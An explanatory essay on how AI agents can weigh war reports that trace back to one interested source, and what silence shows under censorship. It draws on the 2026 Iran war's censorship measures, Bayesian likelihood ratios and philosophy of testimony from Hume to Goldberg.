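# How AI agents should treat single-source claims under wartime censorship

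## What single-source claims and wartime censorship are

Suppose a user asks an AI agent whether a missile hit a power station last night. (An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web or sending a message.) The agent searches and finds a dozen articles in four languages. They all cite the state news agency of one of the countries at war, and that country's police arrest people who film strike sites. The user wants a yes or a no, perhaps because they have family nearby.

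A dozen articles that repeat one state agency's claim are one piece of evidence. If the agency is wrong or lying, all twelve are wrong, and the people who could have shown this face prison for doing so. But state agencies also report real strikes, so an AI agent that dismisses the claim because of its source will sometimes tell a worried relative that nothing happened when something did. The agent therefore has to decide how far to believe the claim, how to word its answer, and whether to act on it.

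### The basic terms

A report is a single published statement that something happened. An outlet is whoever publishes it, such as a newspaper, a television channel or a Telegram account. The origin is the person, body or instrument that first produced the information, such as a nurse who counted the wounded, a ministry's press office or a seismometer. It is often not the outlet. A single-source claim is one whose reports all trace back to one origin, however many outlets carry it, as twelve did with the power station story.

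An interested party is a source that gains or loses by whether people believe its claim. Governments at war are nearly always interested parties. An Iranian agency that announces civilian deaths is one, and so is a Pentagon spokesman who denies them. An interested party's claim is weaker evidence because the source might well have made it even if it were false, though that doesn't mean the claim is false.

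The prior is the probability an agent gives a claim before it considers the report. On a night of heavy bombing, the prior that a missile hit some power station in the country may be high, while the prior for one particular station is much lower. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true, which can only be measured over many answers. If a well-calibrated agent gives many claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them prove true.

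Coverage is the probability that, if an event had happened, somebody would by now have reported it through channels the agent can read. An explosion in central Paris has coverage close to 100% within the hour. A hit on a desert radar station in a country without internet might still have coverage of a few per cent after a week. Wartime censorship is any measure a state takes during a war that stops people from gathering, sending or publishing information. It lowers coverage much more for some events than for others.

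### Where an agent's beliefs about today's news come from

A language model gets most of its information from training, in which its developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts an enormous collection of text well. That collection ends at a date called the training cutoff, but people use the model for months or years afterwards without those numbers changing. A model whose text ended in January 2026 has no information from training about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February, or about the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. If a user mentions either event, the news looks improbable given the model's outdated prior, in which Khamenei is still alive.

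When an agent searches the web, it writes a query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software copies text from the top few into the model's context, the text the model works from while it composes an answer. This process can hide a claim's source. The engine may rank a rewrite above the original, or the copied text may end before the line that names the state agency, which is often well down the article. Two translations of one dispatch can look like two dispatches. Search also cannot return reports that censorship prevented people from writing.

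A user who writes that they are in Shiraz and have just heard an explosion is also an origin, and perhaps the only one the agent will get. A user who asks why the Americans bombed a hospital is assuming that they did, and may just be repeating a headline. The agent usually can't check whether a user is the origin of a claim or is passing it on.

### Iran's internet shutdown

The 2026 war is a useful case because governments on both sides, and several caught between them, restricted reporting at the same time. A timeline in Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) lists a ceasefire on 8 April, a preliminary agreement by June and new American strikes on 8 July. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says large-scale fighting has halted but both sides are still trading strikes, and it lists the conflict as worsening.

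Wartime censorship restricts reporting at different stages. A ban on access keeps people from reaching or recording a site, a ban on transmission keeps them from sending what they recorded, and a ban on publishing forbids newsrooms to print what has reached them.

Iran's government blocked transmission within hours by shutting down the internet nationwide. Connectivity fell to about 4% of normal on the first day and later to about 1%, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks cited in the Committee to Protect Journalists' war timeline (CPJ (2026)). The internet company Cloudflare (2026), which measures traffic, recorded a drop to well under 1% of earlier levels. A slow domestic network stayed up, and SBS (2026) reported that it gave access to state-controlled news and messaging. A small number of users, including some government-linked media, kept limited access to the outside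 through what Iranians call the "white internet". So a resident of Isfahan with a video of a crater had no easy way to send it abroad, while a newsroom with that access could file its version the same day.

The authorities said the shutdown was necessary to prevent cyberattacks, espionage and wartime surveillance, according to Latin Times (2026). That reason is worth taking seriously for a country under air attack, but it can't explain the blackout that the same government imposed from 8 January, during a crackdown on protests (Al-Monitor, 2026). *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026), by the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, also notes that the restrictions began with the protests, months before the war.

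Traffic began to return on 26 May after 2,093 hours of near-total isolation, a NetBlocks count reported in Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026). Iran's government said access was fully restored, but ACLED reported on 5 June that connections were very slow and many platforms still restricted. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) argued that the reopening might be a new, hybrid form of shutdown. By September, access was back to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*, which relays Iran's Tasnim news agency. It also reported a complaint by the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, that filtering undermines the state's own security. Access was hardly open at that earlier level. The American organisation Freedom House has since cut Iran's internet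 freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026), though Radio Farda is funded by the US government and so has a side in this too.

A ban on transmission mostly delays evidence. People who filmed something in March may still have the file, and some could post it after May. An agent asked in the autumn about a strike in the spring should search again, because what it could find in March is a poor guide to what exists by then.

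### Places that reporters could not reach or film

Wartime restrictions can stop people from recording events at all, which leaves nothing to post later. On 10 March Iran's judiciary declared "any filming or reporting" of American or Israeli strikes on Iranian positions to be evidence of cooperation with the enemy, according to CPJ. The intelligence ministry warned that anyone who photographed damaged buildings might be an enemy agent, according to *Tightened restrictions stifle press across Middle East, fogging coverage of war* (2026), a survey of bureau chiefs at the French news agency AFP that ran in The Times of Israel. AFP has a bureau in Tehran, but its journalists could not get to the school in Minab, in southern Iran, where Iranian authorities say a strike killed more than 150 people.

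The Iranian authorities organised press visits to homes, schools, sports stadiums and hospitals that strikes had hit. State media reported civilian casualties but left out military losses. An agent reading Iranian sources will therefore find a lot about civilian damage, nearly all of it from an interested party, and almost nothing about military damage.

The Gulf monarchies, under Iranian missile and drone attack, also went after people with cameras. The fullest account is CPJ's *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent* (2026), which describes the position in May:

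- The United Arab Emirates banned filming or sharing images of strike damage, on pain of up to a year in prison, and detained at least 109 people by a United Nations count.
- Qatar arrested more than 300 people over shared content and alleged rumours.
- In Bahrain a court gave the photojournalist Sayed Baqer Al-Kamel ten years after he filmed a residential area following an apparent strike and shared the footage.
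- Kuwait began by asking the public not to film interceptions. Two weeks later it enacted prison terms of up to ten years for information about military bodies that could undermine "public confidence".

People could still repeat official statements, and Kuwait's interior ministry urged them to rely on those. The Emirati attorney general, Hamad Saif Al-Shamsi, justified the ban by saying such images could cause panic and give a false impression of the country's situation. He also warned about AI-generated fakes. CPJ, which campaigns for journalists, thinks the rules go far beyond security needs. It grants that they have some military logic, since a video of an impact shows the attackers where the missile landed and helps them aim the next one.

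These arrests affect what an agent anywhere in the world can find. After the Emirates detained photojournalists, some global newswires stopped publishing original images of strike damage there, according to a Semafor report that CPJ cites.

The United States mainly restricted reporters' access. AFP, AP, Fox News and the *New York Times* lost their Pentagon credentials in late 2025, when they refused rules that let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expel reporters for requesting information he had not approved for release. Unlike in 2003, the Pentagon did not invite international media such as AFP to travel with military units. On 23 March it introduced new restrictions after a court ruled that some of the old ones were unconstitutional. American outlets could still publish what they found out. According to CPJ's summary of the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers ruling, the government must prove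 "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to stop them.

But they published under threat. Brendan Carr, the chair of the broadcasting regulator, spoke of revoking licences over war coverage, and President Trump threatened to jail journalists who had reported that a second airman was missing. The official complaints in CPJ's timeline are mostly about the coverage itself, whereas Iran and the Emirates cited security. Hegseth accused the press of reporting casualties to make Trump look bad, and Trump accused it of false reporting.

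Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, is not a state, but its restrictions leave similar gaps in reporting. It banned filming in Beirut's southern suburbs, called this a security measure to protect all parties, and ran its own press tours.

### What the Israeli censor held back

Israel has had military censorship for decades, and it mainly restricts publishing. On 1 March the censor sent foreign media a directive, which CPJ obtained. It prohibited live broadcasts during air raid sirens and restricted filming of interceptions and of impacts near security sites. Journalists could cover civilian damage if they left out the exact location, but they needed approval to repost footage from social media. The chief censor, Brigadier General Netanel Kula, said the purpose was to prevent "assistance to the enemy during wartime".

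Less information was missing from Israel than from Iran, and the gaps mainly concerned military sites. Reporters in Israel had working phones, so an agent could learn that a missile had struck an apartment block in Tel Aviv, but it had much less chance of learning whether another had struck an air base. Israeli editors may well have known, and they can publish what they know once the censorship rule lapses.

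Police sometimes went further than the censor. In Haifa on 5 March, municipal officers told crews from CNN, the BBC, Fox News and others to leave. Two of the reporters told CPJ they had been following the censorship guidelines, and journalists said a police spokesperson had confirmed the order had no legal basis. CPJ's timeline stops on 10 April, two days after the ceasefire. The March directive is good evidence about the first weeks of the war, but it doesn't reliably show what Israeli reporters may print in December.

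### Commercial satellite images

Satellite images should fill some of these gaps, because police can't block them as they can block filming on the ground, but the companies that sell the images can withhold them. Planet Labs, a Californian firm, normally releases high-resolution images within hours. In March it delayed them by 96 hours and then by two weeks, saying this was to stop adversaries from using them to target allied personnel and civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). The delay covered all of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. On 4 April, at the US government's request, the firm began to withhold images indefinitely, including those dating back to 9 March (Shakil, 2026, for Reuters).

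The request asked companies to comply "voluntarily", in the wording Planet gave the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). Planet still released some images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. It told customers by email that Washington had made the request to all imagery providers. Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* contradicted this, reporting that the government had not contacted the other providers, which applied their own controls.

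In early July, Planet reversed course and reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), from the trade outlet SatNews, reported the reversal, and *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) gave the number of images. The censorship had delayed access to those images by up to four months.

Reports of what has happened since also pose a single-source problem. On 11 November, the *New York Times* ran an opinion piece by Ollie Ballinger, an analyst who works with such images, and the journalist Zach Toombs. The next day, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) reported in *Egypt Independent* that the newspaper had "revealed new pressures" on satellite companies. On 29 November, the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi published *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle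 East Imagery* (2026), which identifies the source as an opinion piece and mentions that Planet had partly restored access by the time of writing. It also relays Ballinger and Toombs's point that early images had shown more damage to American bases than the Trump administration admitted, which gives Washington an interest in restricting imagery beyond the safety of its troops.

NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), published on 2 December, seems to draw on the same piece. It credits the *New York Times* but drops the word "opinion", leaves out the restored access and puts the restrictions in the present tense. An agent that searched that week could easily have concluded, from several outlets in several languages, that Washington had just imposed a new ban. The newest fact in the story was the House Intelligence Committee's request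 for a plan to regulate the industry. Militarnyi calls the expert, Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, but NEWSru calls him its current head.

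## How far one report should move belief

An agent that has traced a dozen articles to one state agency still has to decide how much to trust that agency. Suppose that before reading the articles, the agent thought there was a 10% chance that a missile hit a certain power station last night. How far the agency's report should move that estimate depends on how likely the agency would be to publish the claim if a missile had hit the station, and how likely it would be to publish it if none had.

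### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines these quantities. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If C is the claim and R is the fact that this source has made this report, the same rule in symbols is

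P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = ( P(C) / P(not C) ) × ( P(R | C) / P(R | not C) )

where the upright bar means "given that". The posterior odds, on the left, are the odds after the agent has taken the report into account. The prior odds are the prior rewritten as odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make it if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

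Suppose a careful source, such as a local reporter who checks before she publishes, would report the strike with probability 0.9 if it had happened. If it hadn't, she would still report one with probability 0.15, perhaps because she mistook a fire at a fuel depot for a missile strike. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.15 = 6, so it raises the odds of a strike from 1:9 to 6:9, and the probability from 10% to 40%.

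Over a thousand nights like this one, a missile would hit the station on 100, and she would report 90 of those hits. She would also wrongly report a hit on 135 of the other 900 nights. Of her 225 reports, 90 would be true, which is 40%. Her false reports would outnumber her true ones because the station isn't hit on most nights.

The philosopher of science John Earman gives a more extreme case in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). An urn holds one white ball, and the rest are black. A witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten says that a ball drawn at random is white. If the urn holds two balls, the probability that she is right is 90%. If it holds a thousand, the probability is about 0.9%, although she is just as reliable.

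### What an interested party's word is worth

Now suppose the only report comes from the attacking army's spokesman, who wants the public to think the raid succeeded. He would announce a hit with probability 0.9 if the missile had struck the station and 0.6 if it had missed. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so belief in a hit rises from 10% to only about 14%.

Or suppose the energy ministry of the country under attack, which has insisted for weeks that the grid is intact, reports that a missile has hit the station. This is an admission against interest, a statement that harms the party making it. The ministry would admit a real hit with a probability of only 0.3, but it would almost never admit a hit that hadn't happened, say with a probability of 0.01. The ratio of these probabilities is 30, so belief rises to about 77%.

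| Who reports the hit | Probability of the report if true | Probability of the report if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful local reporter | 0.9 | 0.15 | 6 | 40% |
| Attacker's spokesman | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Ministry admitting a loss | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 77% |

The spokesman is just as likely as the reporter to announce a real hit, but his word is worth less because he is more likely to announce a hit when the missile missed. The ministry conceals most real hits, yet its report of a hit moves belief furthest because it would very rarely report one that didn't happen. Knowing that a source is biased therefore doesn't help an agent much. The agent needs to estimate how often that source would make this particular claim if the claim were false.

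The spokesman's word is still some evidence. As Earman points out, a witness who would probably report an event even if it hadn't happened can still provide evidence for it, as long as she would be even more likely to report it if it had. An agent that ignores everything the warring governments announce is in effect giving each of them a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means treating their announcements as equally likely whether true or false, and that is unlikely to be accurate.

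The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose a defence ministry says an air base is undamaged after 80% of hits, but on only 20% of nights without one. Its denial should then raise the agent's belief in a hit from 10% to about 31%. But an agent would need a long record of that ministry's denials before reasoning this way, because otherwise it could treat any denial as evidence that the denied event happened.

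Interested parties avoid some lies because they might be caught. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the philosopher David Hume wrote that nobody would trust testimony if people felt no shame when caught in a falsehood. He wanted witnesses who had reputations to lose and who described events so public that a lie was bound to come out. Wartime censorship removes much of that risk. When police arrest anyone who films a strike site, officials can more safely make a false claim about it. This raises the probability that they would issue the report if it were false, even if they are no less honest than before.

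Whether a statement is an admission depends on what the party wants people to believe. Iranian state media left out military losses, so an Iranian report of a wrecked radar would be an admission, while a report of a damaged school is not. Likewise, the Pentagon makes an admission when it confirms damage to an American base, but not when it announces that it destroyed an Iranian launcher. Governments sometimes have reasons to make false admissions. They might concede a small hit to hide a worse one, or exaggerate damage so that the enemy doesn't strike the same place again. If the energy ministry would make a false admission with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01, its ratio drops from 30 to 6, and its report should move belief no more than the local reporter's.

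A witness who no longer has a reason to lie provides weaker evidence than one whose statement harms her own interests. Hume discusses witnesses who said that the Roman emperor Vespasian had cured a blind man with his spittle, and who repeated the story after his dynasty had fallen and nobody could reward them for it. Hume thought it hard to imagine better evidence for a miracle, but he still didn't believe it because his prior for such a cure was so low.

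### Taking a claim apart

War reports usually combine several claims. Suppose the state agency in the power station story writes that an American missile hit the station and killed 30 workers. Something other than an American missile may have hit the station, or an American missile may have hit it without killing 30 people. Each claim has its own prior, and the agency has a different incentive to lie about each.

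The agency gains little by inventing an explosion that half the city would have heard. It has a much stronger motive to blame the Americans if one of its own side's air defence missiles fell on the station. It could have reason to either inflate or understate the death toll, since a high number causes outrage abroad and a low one protects morale at home. An agent might end up at 80% that something hit the station, 60% that the missile was American if so, and 30% that about 30 people died if both of those are true. These multiply to about 14% for the whole sentence. An agent that judged the sentence as one claim would call it probably false, and the worried relative who asked might conclude that the station was untouched, even though the agent puts the chance of a hit at 80%.

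Hume judged the parts of a story separately in this way. He imagined that every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth died on 1 January 1600, that her doctors and the whole court saw her before and after her death, that Parliament proclaimed her successor, and that a month after her burial she returned and ruled for three more years. He wrote that he would believe the public events but conclude that somebody had faked the death. He also asked what would have happened if Caesar's and Pompey's factions had each claimed victory at Pharsalia and each side's historians had backed its claim. Later readers could not have worked out who won, but they would have had no reason to doubt that the battle took place.

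Sources also differ in what they are able to know. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity (the speaker believes what she asserts) and competence (if she sincerely asserts this particular thing, it is true). In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she argues that a listener may presume competence about familiar things, such as what people see around them or did that morning, but not about subjects on which people are often wrong. A user in Shiraz who has just heard an explosion is a good witness to the loud bang but a poor witness to whose missile caused it.

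The credibility of one part of a report affects the credibility of the others. If the agent learns that the agency made up the death toll, it should also trust the agency's account of the missile less.

### Whether to trust a speaker by default

In the cases so far, the agent could estimate how often a source makes false claims. But often it has no track record to use, and philosophers have disagreed for more than 250 years about whether a listener needs one before believing what someone tells her.

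Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence," and he thought people trust testimony only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. If a witness describes something very unusual, the listener's experience of witnesses supports the report, while her experience of the world counts against it. She should side with the stronger, but only with the confidence that remains after she subtracts the weaker. Hume concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

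Faulkner argues in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* (1998) that, for Hume, people learn about human nature by comparing reports with facts and use that knowledge to decide whom to believe, rather than simply tallying a speaker's past hits and misses. This reading makes Hume more useful in a war. A state agency may have an excellent record on football results and the weather, but that record is very weak evidence that its casualty reports are accurate, because its motives there are different.

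Philosophers call Hume's position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to other kinds of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, for thinking a speaker reliable. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady, who revived the subject in 1992, objected that nobody could collect such evidence without going in a circle, because you need Bill's word to check Alice's, and Carly's or Alice's to check Bill's.

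Fricker accepts that we can't justify our trust in testimony as a whole without relying on testimony, since children learn their language and much of what they know about the world by simply trusting people. She defends a local requirement instead, that the listener have grounds for trusting this speaker about this one statement. The listener gets those grounds by working out why the speaker made it. If a reliable friend claims to have seen a flying saucer, she may be joking, have gone mad, or really have seen one, and whether you believe her depends on which explanation you settle on. Fricker thinks a good explanation should override a speaker's past record when the two conflict. She also allows that a habitual liar can be trustworthy about a single statement, so a ministry that has denied hits for weeks can still be trustworthy when it concedes one.

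Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid took the opposite view. In a passage from his 1764 *Inquiry*, quoted in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010), he argued that God gave people a natural tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. He thought that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, and that nobody lies "without some temptation". Coady wanted to give testimony the same standing as perception and memory, so that "Jones told me" can be as good an answer as "I saw it".

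Tyler Burge gave this view its best-known modern form in 1993. Burge's Acceptance Principle, as Herbert (2025) sets it out in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, is that a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Fricker describes a general right to trust speakers without assessing them as a charter for the gullible. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey challenge Burge's view with the example of a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but no reason to believe it either. Reductionists, in turn, have difficulty explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel can reasonably believe the answer.

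The two camps reach similar conclusions about a lone report from a government at war. Reid trusts testimony unless the speaker is tempted to lie, and a government at war has many temptations to lie. Burge's principle lets an agent accept what it is told unless there are stronger reasons not to, and the agent has such a reason once it notices that the source is an interested party. That reason may not be enough to reject the claim, but the agent can no longer accept it just because somebody asserted it.

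Herbert's argument for default trust also depends on conditions that war disturbs. He compares a listener who believes everybody to someone drawing marbles blindfolded from a jar with 90 red and 10 blue ones. Just as she will mostly draw red, the listener will mostly be right, because most people are honest. They are honest partly because liars lose their reputations and other people's help. But Herbert stresses that a way of forming beliefs is reliable only in the right surroundings, as eyesight is in good light. Where people risk prison for publishing true reports, as the photojournalist in Bahrain did, fewer of the reports that reach a listener will be true.

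The camps disagree more about a stranger. Suppose a new Telegram account with no history posts that the station is on fire. Burge's principle allows the agent to believe the post if there is no reason to doubt it. Fricker would also presume sincerity, but only if the listener is alert to signs of lying, many of which she expects to find in the speaker's tone and manner. A two-line post gives the agent neither. Even people with the speaker in front of them are bad at detecting lies. In a review of 384 research samples, which Herbert quotes, Bond and DePaulo found that people tell lies from truths at rates within a few points of 50%. The agent can still ask whether the account's owner could have seen the fire, and who would gain from a fake. If it can't answer either question, it should give the post a modest likelihood ratio.

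An AI agent can't meet the reductionists' strict standard, which requires reasons for trust that don't themselves rest on testimony. A person can visit a friend who claims to have a puppy and look for it, but nearly everything a language model has to go on is something somebody wrote. Under that standard, it could believe hardly anything, so it has to check reports against other reports. It can also ask, as Fricker does, why this source would make this claim now. The answer helps it estimate how often the source would make the claim falsely.

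### Where the numbers come from

One objection to this arithmetic is that the numbers are made up. Nobody has measured the spokesman's 0.6, and an agent that multiplies one guess by another may get a precise but meaningless answer.

The agent can handle some of this uncertainty by using ranges and checking whether its conclusion holds across them. Suppose it can only place the prior between 5% and 20%. If the spokesman's likelihood ratio is between 1.1 and 2, belief after his announcement is between about 5% and 33%. A hit is still less likely than not throughout that range, so the agent can rely on that conclusion without settling on a number. If the local reporter's ratio is between 3 and 10, belief after her report is between about 14% and 71%. The agent can then conclude that a hit is much more likely than it was before her report, but it can't tell whether a hit is more likely than not.

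An agent can also work backwards. Raising a belief from 10% to 50% takes a report with a likelihood ratio of 9. Since a source can report real hits with a probability of at most 1, a ratio of 9 requires it to announce false ones on at most one in nine of the nights when nothing happened. An agent may not know whether the spokesman's rate of false announcements is 0.4 or 0.7, but if it is confident that the rate is above one in nine, it should keep its belief below 50%.

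An agent could estimate some of these figures by counting how many of an army's earlier claims later proved true, which is roughly what Hume had in mind. But censorship distorts that record, because outsiders could check only some of the claims, and officials may well have been most careful about those. An army's accuracy about damaged apartment blocks is therefore a poor guide to its statements about air bases. Sometimes an honest range runs from 5% to 90%, in which case the agent doesn't know whether the claim is true and can't work it out with a formula.

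### Priors when surprising things keep happening

A second objection is that wars often produce events that would have seemed absurd a month earlier, so an agent that relies on ordinary priors will reject true reports. Hume gives an example that is awkward for his own theory, in which an Indian prince who had never seen ice refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", but the prince was wrong. In a note, Hume adds that people in Sumatra, who have never seen Muscovy in winter, can't be sure what happens to water there. A model whose training text ended before a war began is in a similar position.

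The agent can fix most of this problem by taking its prior from this war rather than from peacetime. If missiles have been hitting about three in ten of the country's power stations each night, the prior that any one of them was hit on a given night is 30%. The local reporter's claim alone would raise that to 72%, and the spokesman's alone would raise it to 39%. But the agent must base the 30% on evidence other than the report it is judging, or it will count that report twice.

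Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's theorem after Bayes's death, argued in a 1768 reply to Hume (reprinted by Earman) that improbability alone does not make an honest witness less credible. Newspapers mostly print unusual things. If a newspaper is right about such things two times in three, its report that lightning has killed a man is probably true, however rare such deaths are. People also believe an ordinary report of a winning lottery number, although the odds against any given number are enormous.

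Earman shows that Price was right about the lottery but not in general. The urn is a counterexample because a witness who misreports a black ball can only call it white, whereas in a lottery her mistakes can fall on any losing number. If she is right 90% of the time and has no favourite among the wrong answers, she will hardly ever name 79 by mistake, so when she names it, the probability that it won is 90%, however many tickets there are. This no longer holds if she favours 79, for example because she has bet on it.

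How far a report should move an agent's belief depends on which mistakes the source tends to make, as well as how often it makes them. Suppose a missile has hit exactly one of a country's hundred power stations, and each is equally likely to be the one hit, so each has a prior probability of 1%. A reporter who is right nine times in ten, and whose mistakes are spread evenly across the other stations, names the station beside the children's hospital. The agent should be 90% confident that she is right. Now suppose an official is also right nine times in ten, but whenever he misreports a hit on another station, he names the one beside the hospital, because that makes the enemy look worst. If he names that station, the probability that it was hit is only about 8%.

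Price imagined a group of people who have bet on which number will come first in a lottery. They will doubt someone who knows about the bet and reports the number they chose, even if he has no money on it, but they will believe a stranger who reports the same number without having heard of the bet. In a war, that stranger could be a grid engineer who logged the minute a line lost power, before either government had claimed or denied a strike.

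Price also conceded that remarkable events tempt people to deceive. War makes both surprising events and false reports more common. Suppose it raises the prior from 10% to 30%, but confusion and rumour triple the local reporter's false-alarm rate from 0.15 to 0.45. Her likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 2, and her report raises belief to 46%, not much higher than the 40% it reached when the prior was 10%.

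## What silence shows when reporting is banned

The local reporter's claim raised the estimated probability of a hit on the power station from 10% to 40%. Suppose a day passes and nobody else reports a hit. In a country with an open press, that silence is a good reason to think she made a mistake. If the internet is down and police arrest anyone with a camera, it is hardly any reason to think so, because other people would struggle to report even a real hit.

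### Goldberg's argument

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, examined a piece of reasoning that most people use without noticing. It runs as follows:

1. If the claim were true, I would have heard about it by now.
2. I have not heard about it.
3. So the claim is false.

An AI agent that takes an empty search result to mean that nothing happened is assuming that it would have found a report if something had. Bayruns García's *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because she would have learned of it from the *New York Times*. Goldberg gives five conditions that together make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided it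 is true and not just by luck. Unlike Victoria, an agent asking about the power station during a news blackout does not meet all five.

| Condition | Canada declares war | The power station in a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Some source is disposed to report such events | The *New York Times* | Local reporters and the state agency |
| It reliably uncovers and publishes them | Yes | Reporters can't send their work, and the agency leaves out what the state wants hidden |
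| It has had enough time | An hour is enough | A month may be too short |
| The listener has met no report | Yes | Yes, apart from the first reporter's |
| The listener would come across a report if there were one | Yes, if her internet works | Only if the agent searches in the right language |

Goldberg sets a different test for whether someone is justified in reasoning this way. The person has to be sensitive to how news gets made and spread in her community, so that she expects reports only where they are likely to come. Victoria would still be justified if, unknown to her, her newspapers couldn't report declarations of war during that one hour. An agent that has read about Iran's shutdown isn't in the same position, because it knows that reports may be blocked.

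Even without a ban, it can be a mistake to infer that a claim is false because no one has reported it. In an essay in the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but few news outlets had covered it. Bayruns García imagines a white factory worker in 1980s Detroit who hears that police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. The worker dismisses this because he assumes his newspaper would have reported it, but racial prejudice had kept such stories out.

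### Putting a number on silence

Bayes' rule applies to silence as it does to reports. The likelihood ratio of silence is

(1 − coverage) / (1 − false-report rate)

The top line is the probability that no further report appears if a missile hit the station, and the bottom line is the same probability if no missile hit it. The false-report rate is the chance that somebody else would by now have wrongly reported a hit. This rate is rarely zero, even for very public facts. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in 2012, while he was alive.

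This example uses 1,000 claims like the local reporter's, 400 true and 600 false, and a false-report rate of 0.02. With an open press and coverage of 0.9, 40 of the true claims and 588 of the false ones are met with silence. Only 6% of these claims are true, so a day of silence lowers belief from 40% to 6%. Under a blackout with coverage of 0.1, 360 of the true claims and the same 588 false ones are met with silence, so belief falls only to 38%.

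| Conditions | Coverage | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief after a silent day, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open press | 0.9 | 0.10 | 6% |
| Reporters work under heavy restrictions | 0.5 | 0.51 | 25% |
| Blackout | 0.1 | 0.92 | 38% |

The agent needs only a rough estimate of the false-report rate. With an open press, raising that rate tenfold to 0.2 changes the agent's belief after silence only from 6% to 8%. Coverage matters much more, and it is easy to overestimate because several things must happen before a report reaches the agent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody with a phone saw the damage, a 50% chance that this person dared to send a picture and managed it, a 90% chance that an outlet has published it by now, and a 60% chance that the agent's search finds it. Multiplying these gives coverage of about 22%, although none of them looks especially low. At that coverage,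 silence lowers the agent's belief only from 40% to 35%.

The agent can improve the last of those figures by searching in Persian as well as English, or by searching for the district's name as well as the station's. It can also test its estimate of coverage against similar events it knows about from other sources. If engineers' records show that ten power stations were hit, and local media mentioned two of those strikes at the time, their coverage was about 20%.

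Coverage also varies between events in the same city. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran is the first war of the social media age* notes that the Gulf authorities could do little to hide the smoke over burning fuel tanks at the Dubai and Kuwait airports. A missile that goes through a hangar roof makes much less smoke. An agent might therefore put coverage at 0.9 for a fuel fire and 0.1 for a hangar strike, even if the same ban applies to both.

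### What selective bans leave visible

When a state allows people to film some kinds of damage but not others, it changes how the whole war appears. Suppose 100 missiles hit homes and 100 hit military bases. If 80% of the hits on homes are reported but only 5% of the hits on bases, an agent will find 80 reports of damaged homes and five of damaged bases. It could easily conclude that the attacker was aiming at civilians, even though half the missiles hit military targets.

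In June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran, 36 Iranian missiles hit residential areas in Israel and six more hit five military bases. *The Jerusalem Post* says the base hits were not public in Israel until a British newspaper, *The Telegraph*, reported them, and that it confirmed them independently. Until then, a reader in Israel who counted only published hits would have concluded that none had struck bases, when at least one in seven had. The Israeli journalist Raviv Drucker, quoted in *The Express Tribune* (2025), said that as a result "people don't realise how precise the Iranians were".

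*The Telegraph* got its figures from academics at Oregon State University, who look for bomb damage in satellite radar data. They said absolute confirmation would require satellite photographs or reporting at the bases. *The Jerusalem Post* describes the damage from the missing hits at the bases as more minor than the damage at some of the residential sites. An agent that learns a censor has hidden some of the damage shouldn't assume it was the worst of it.

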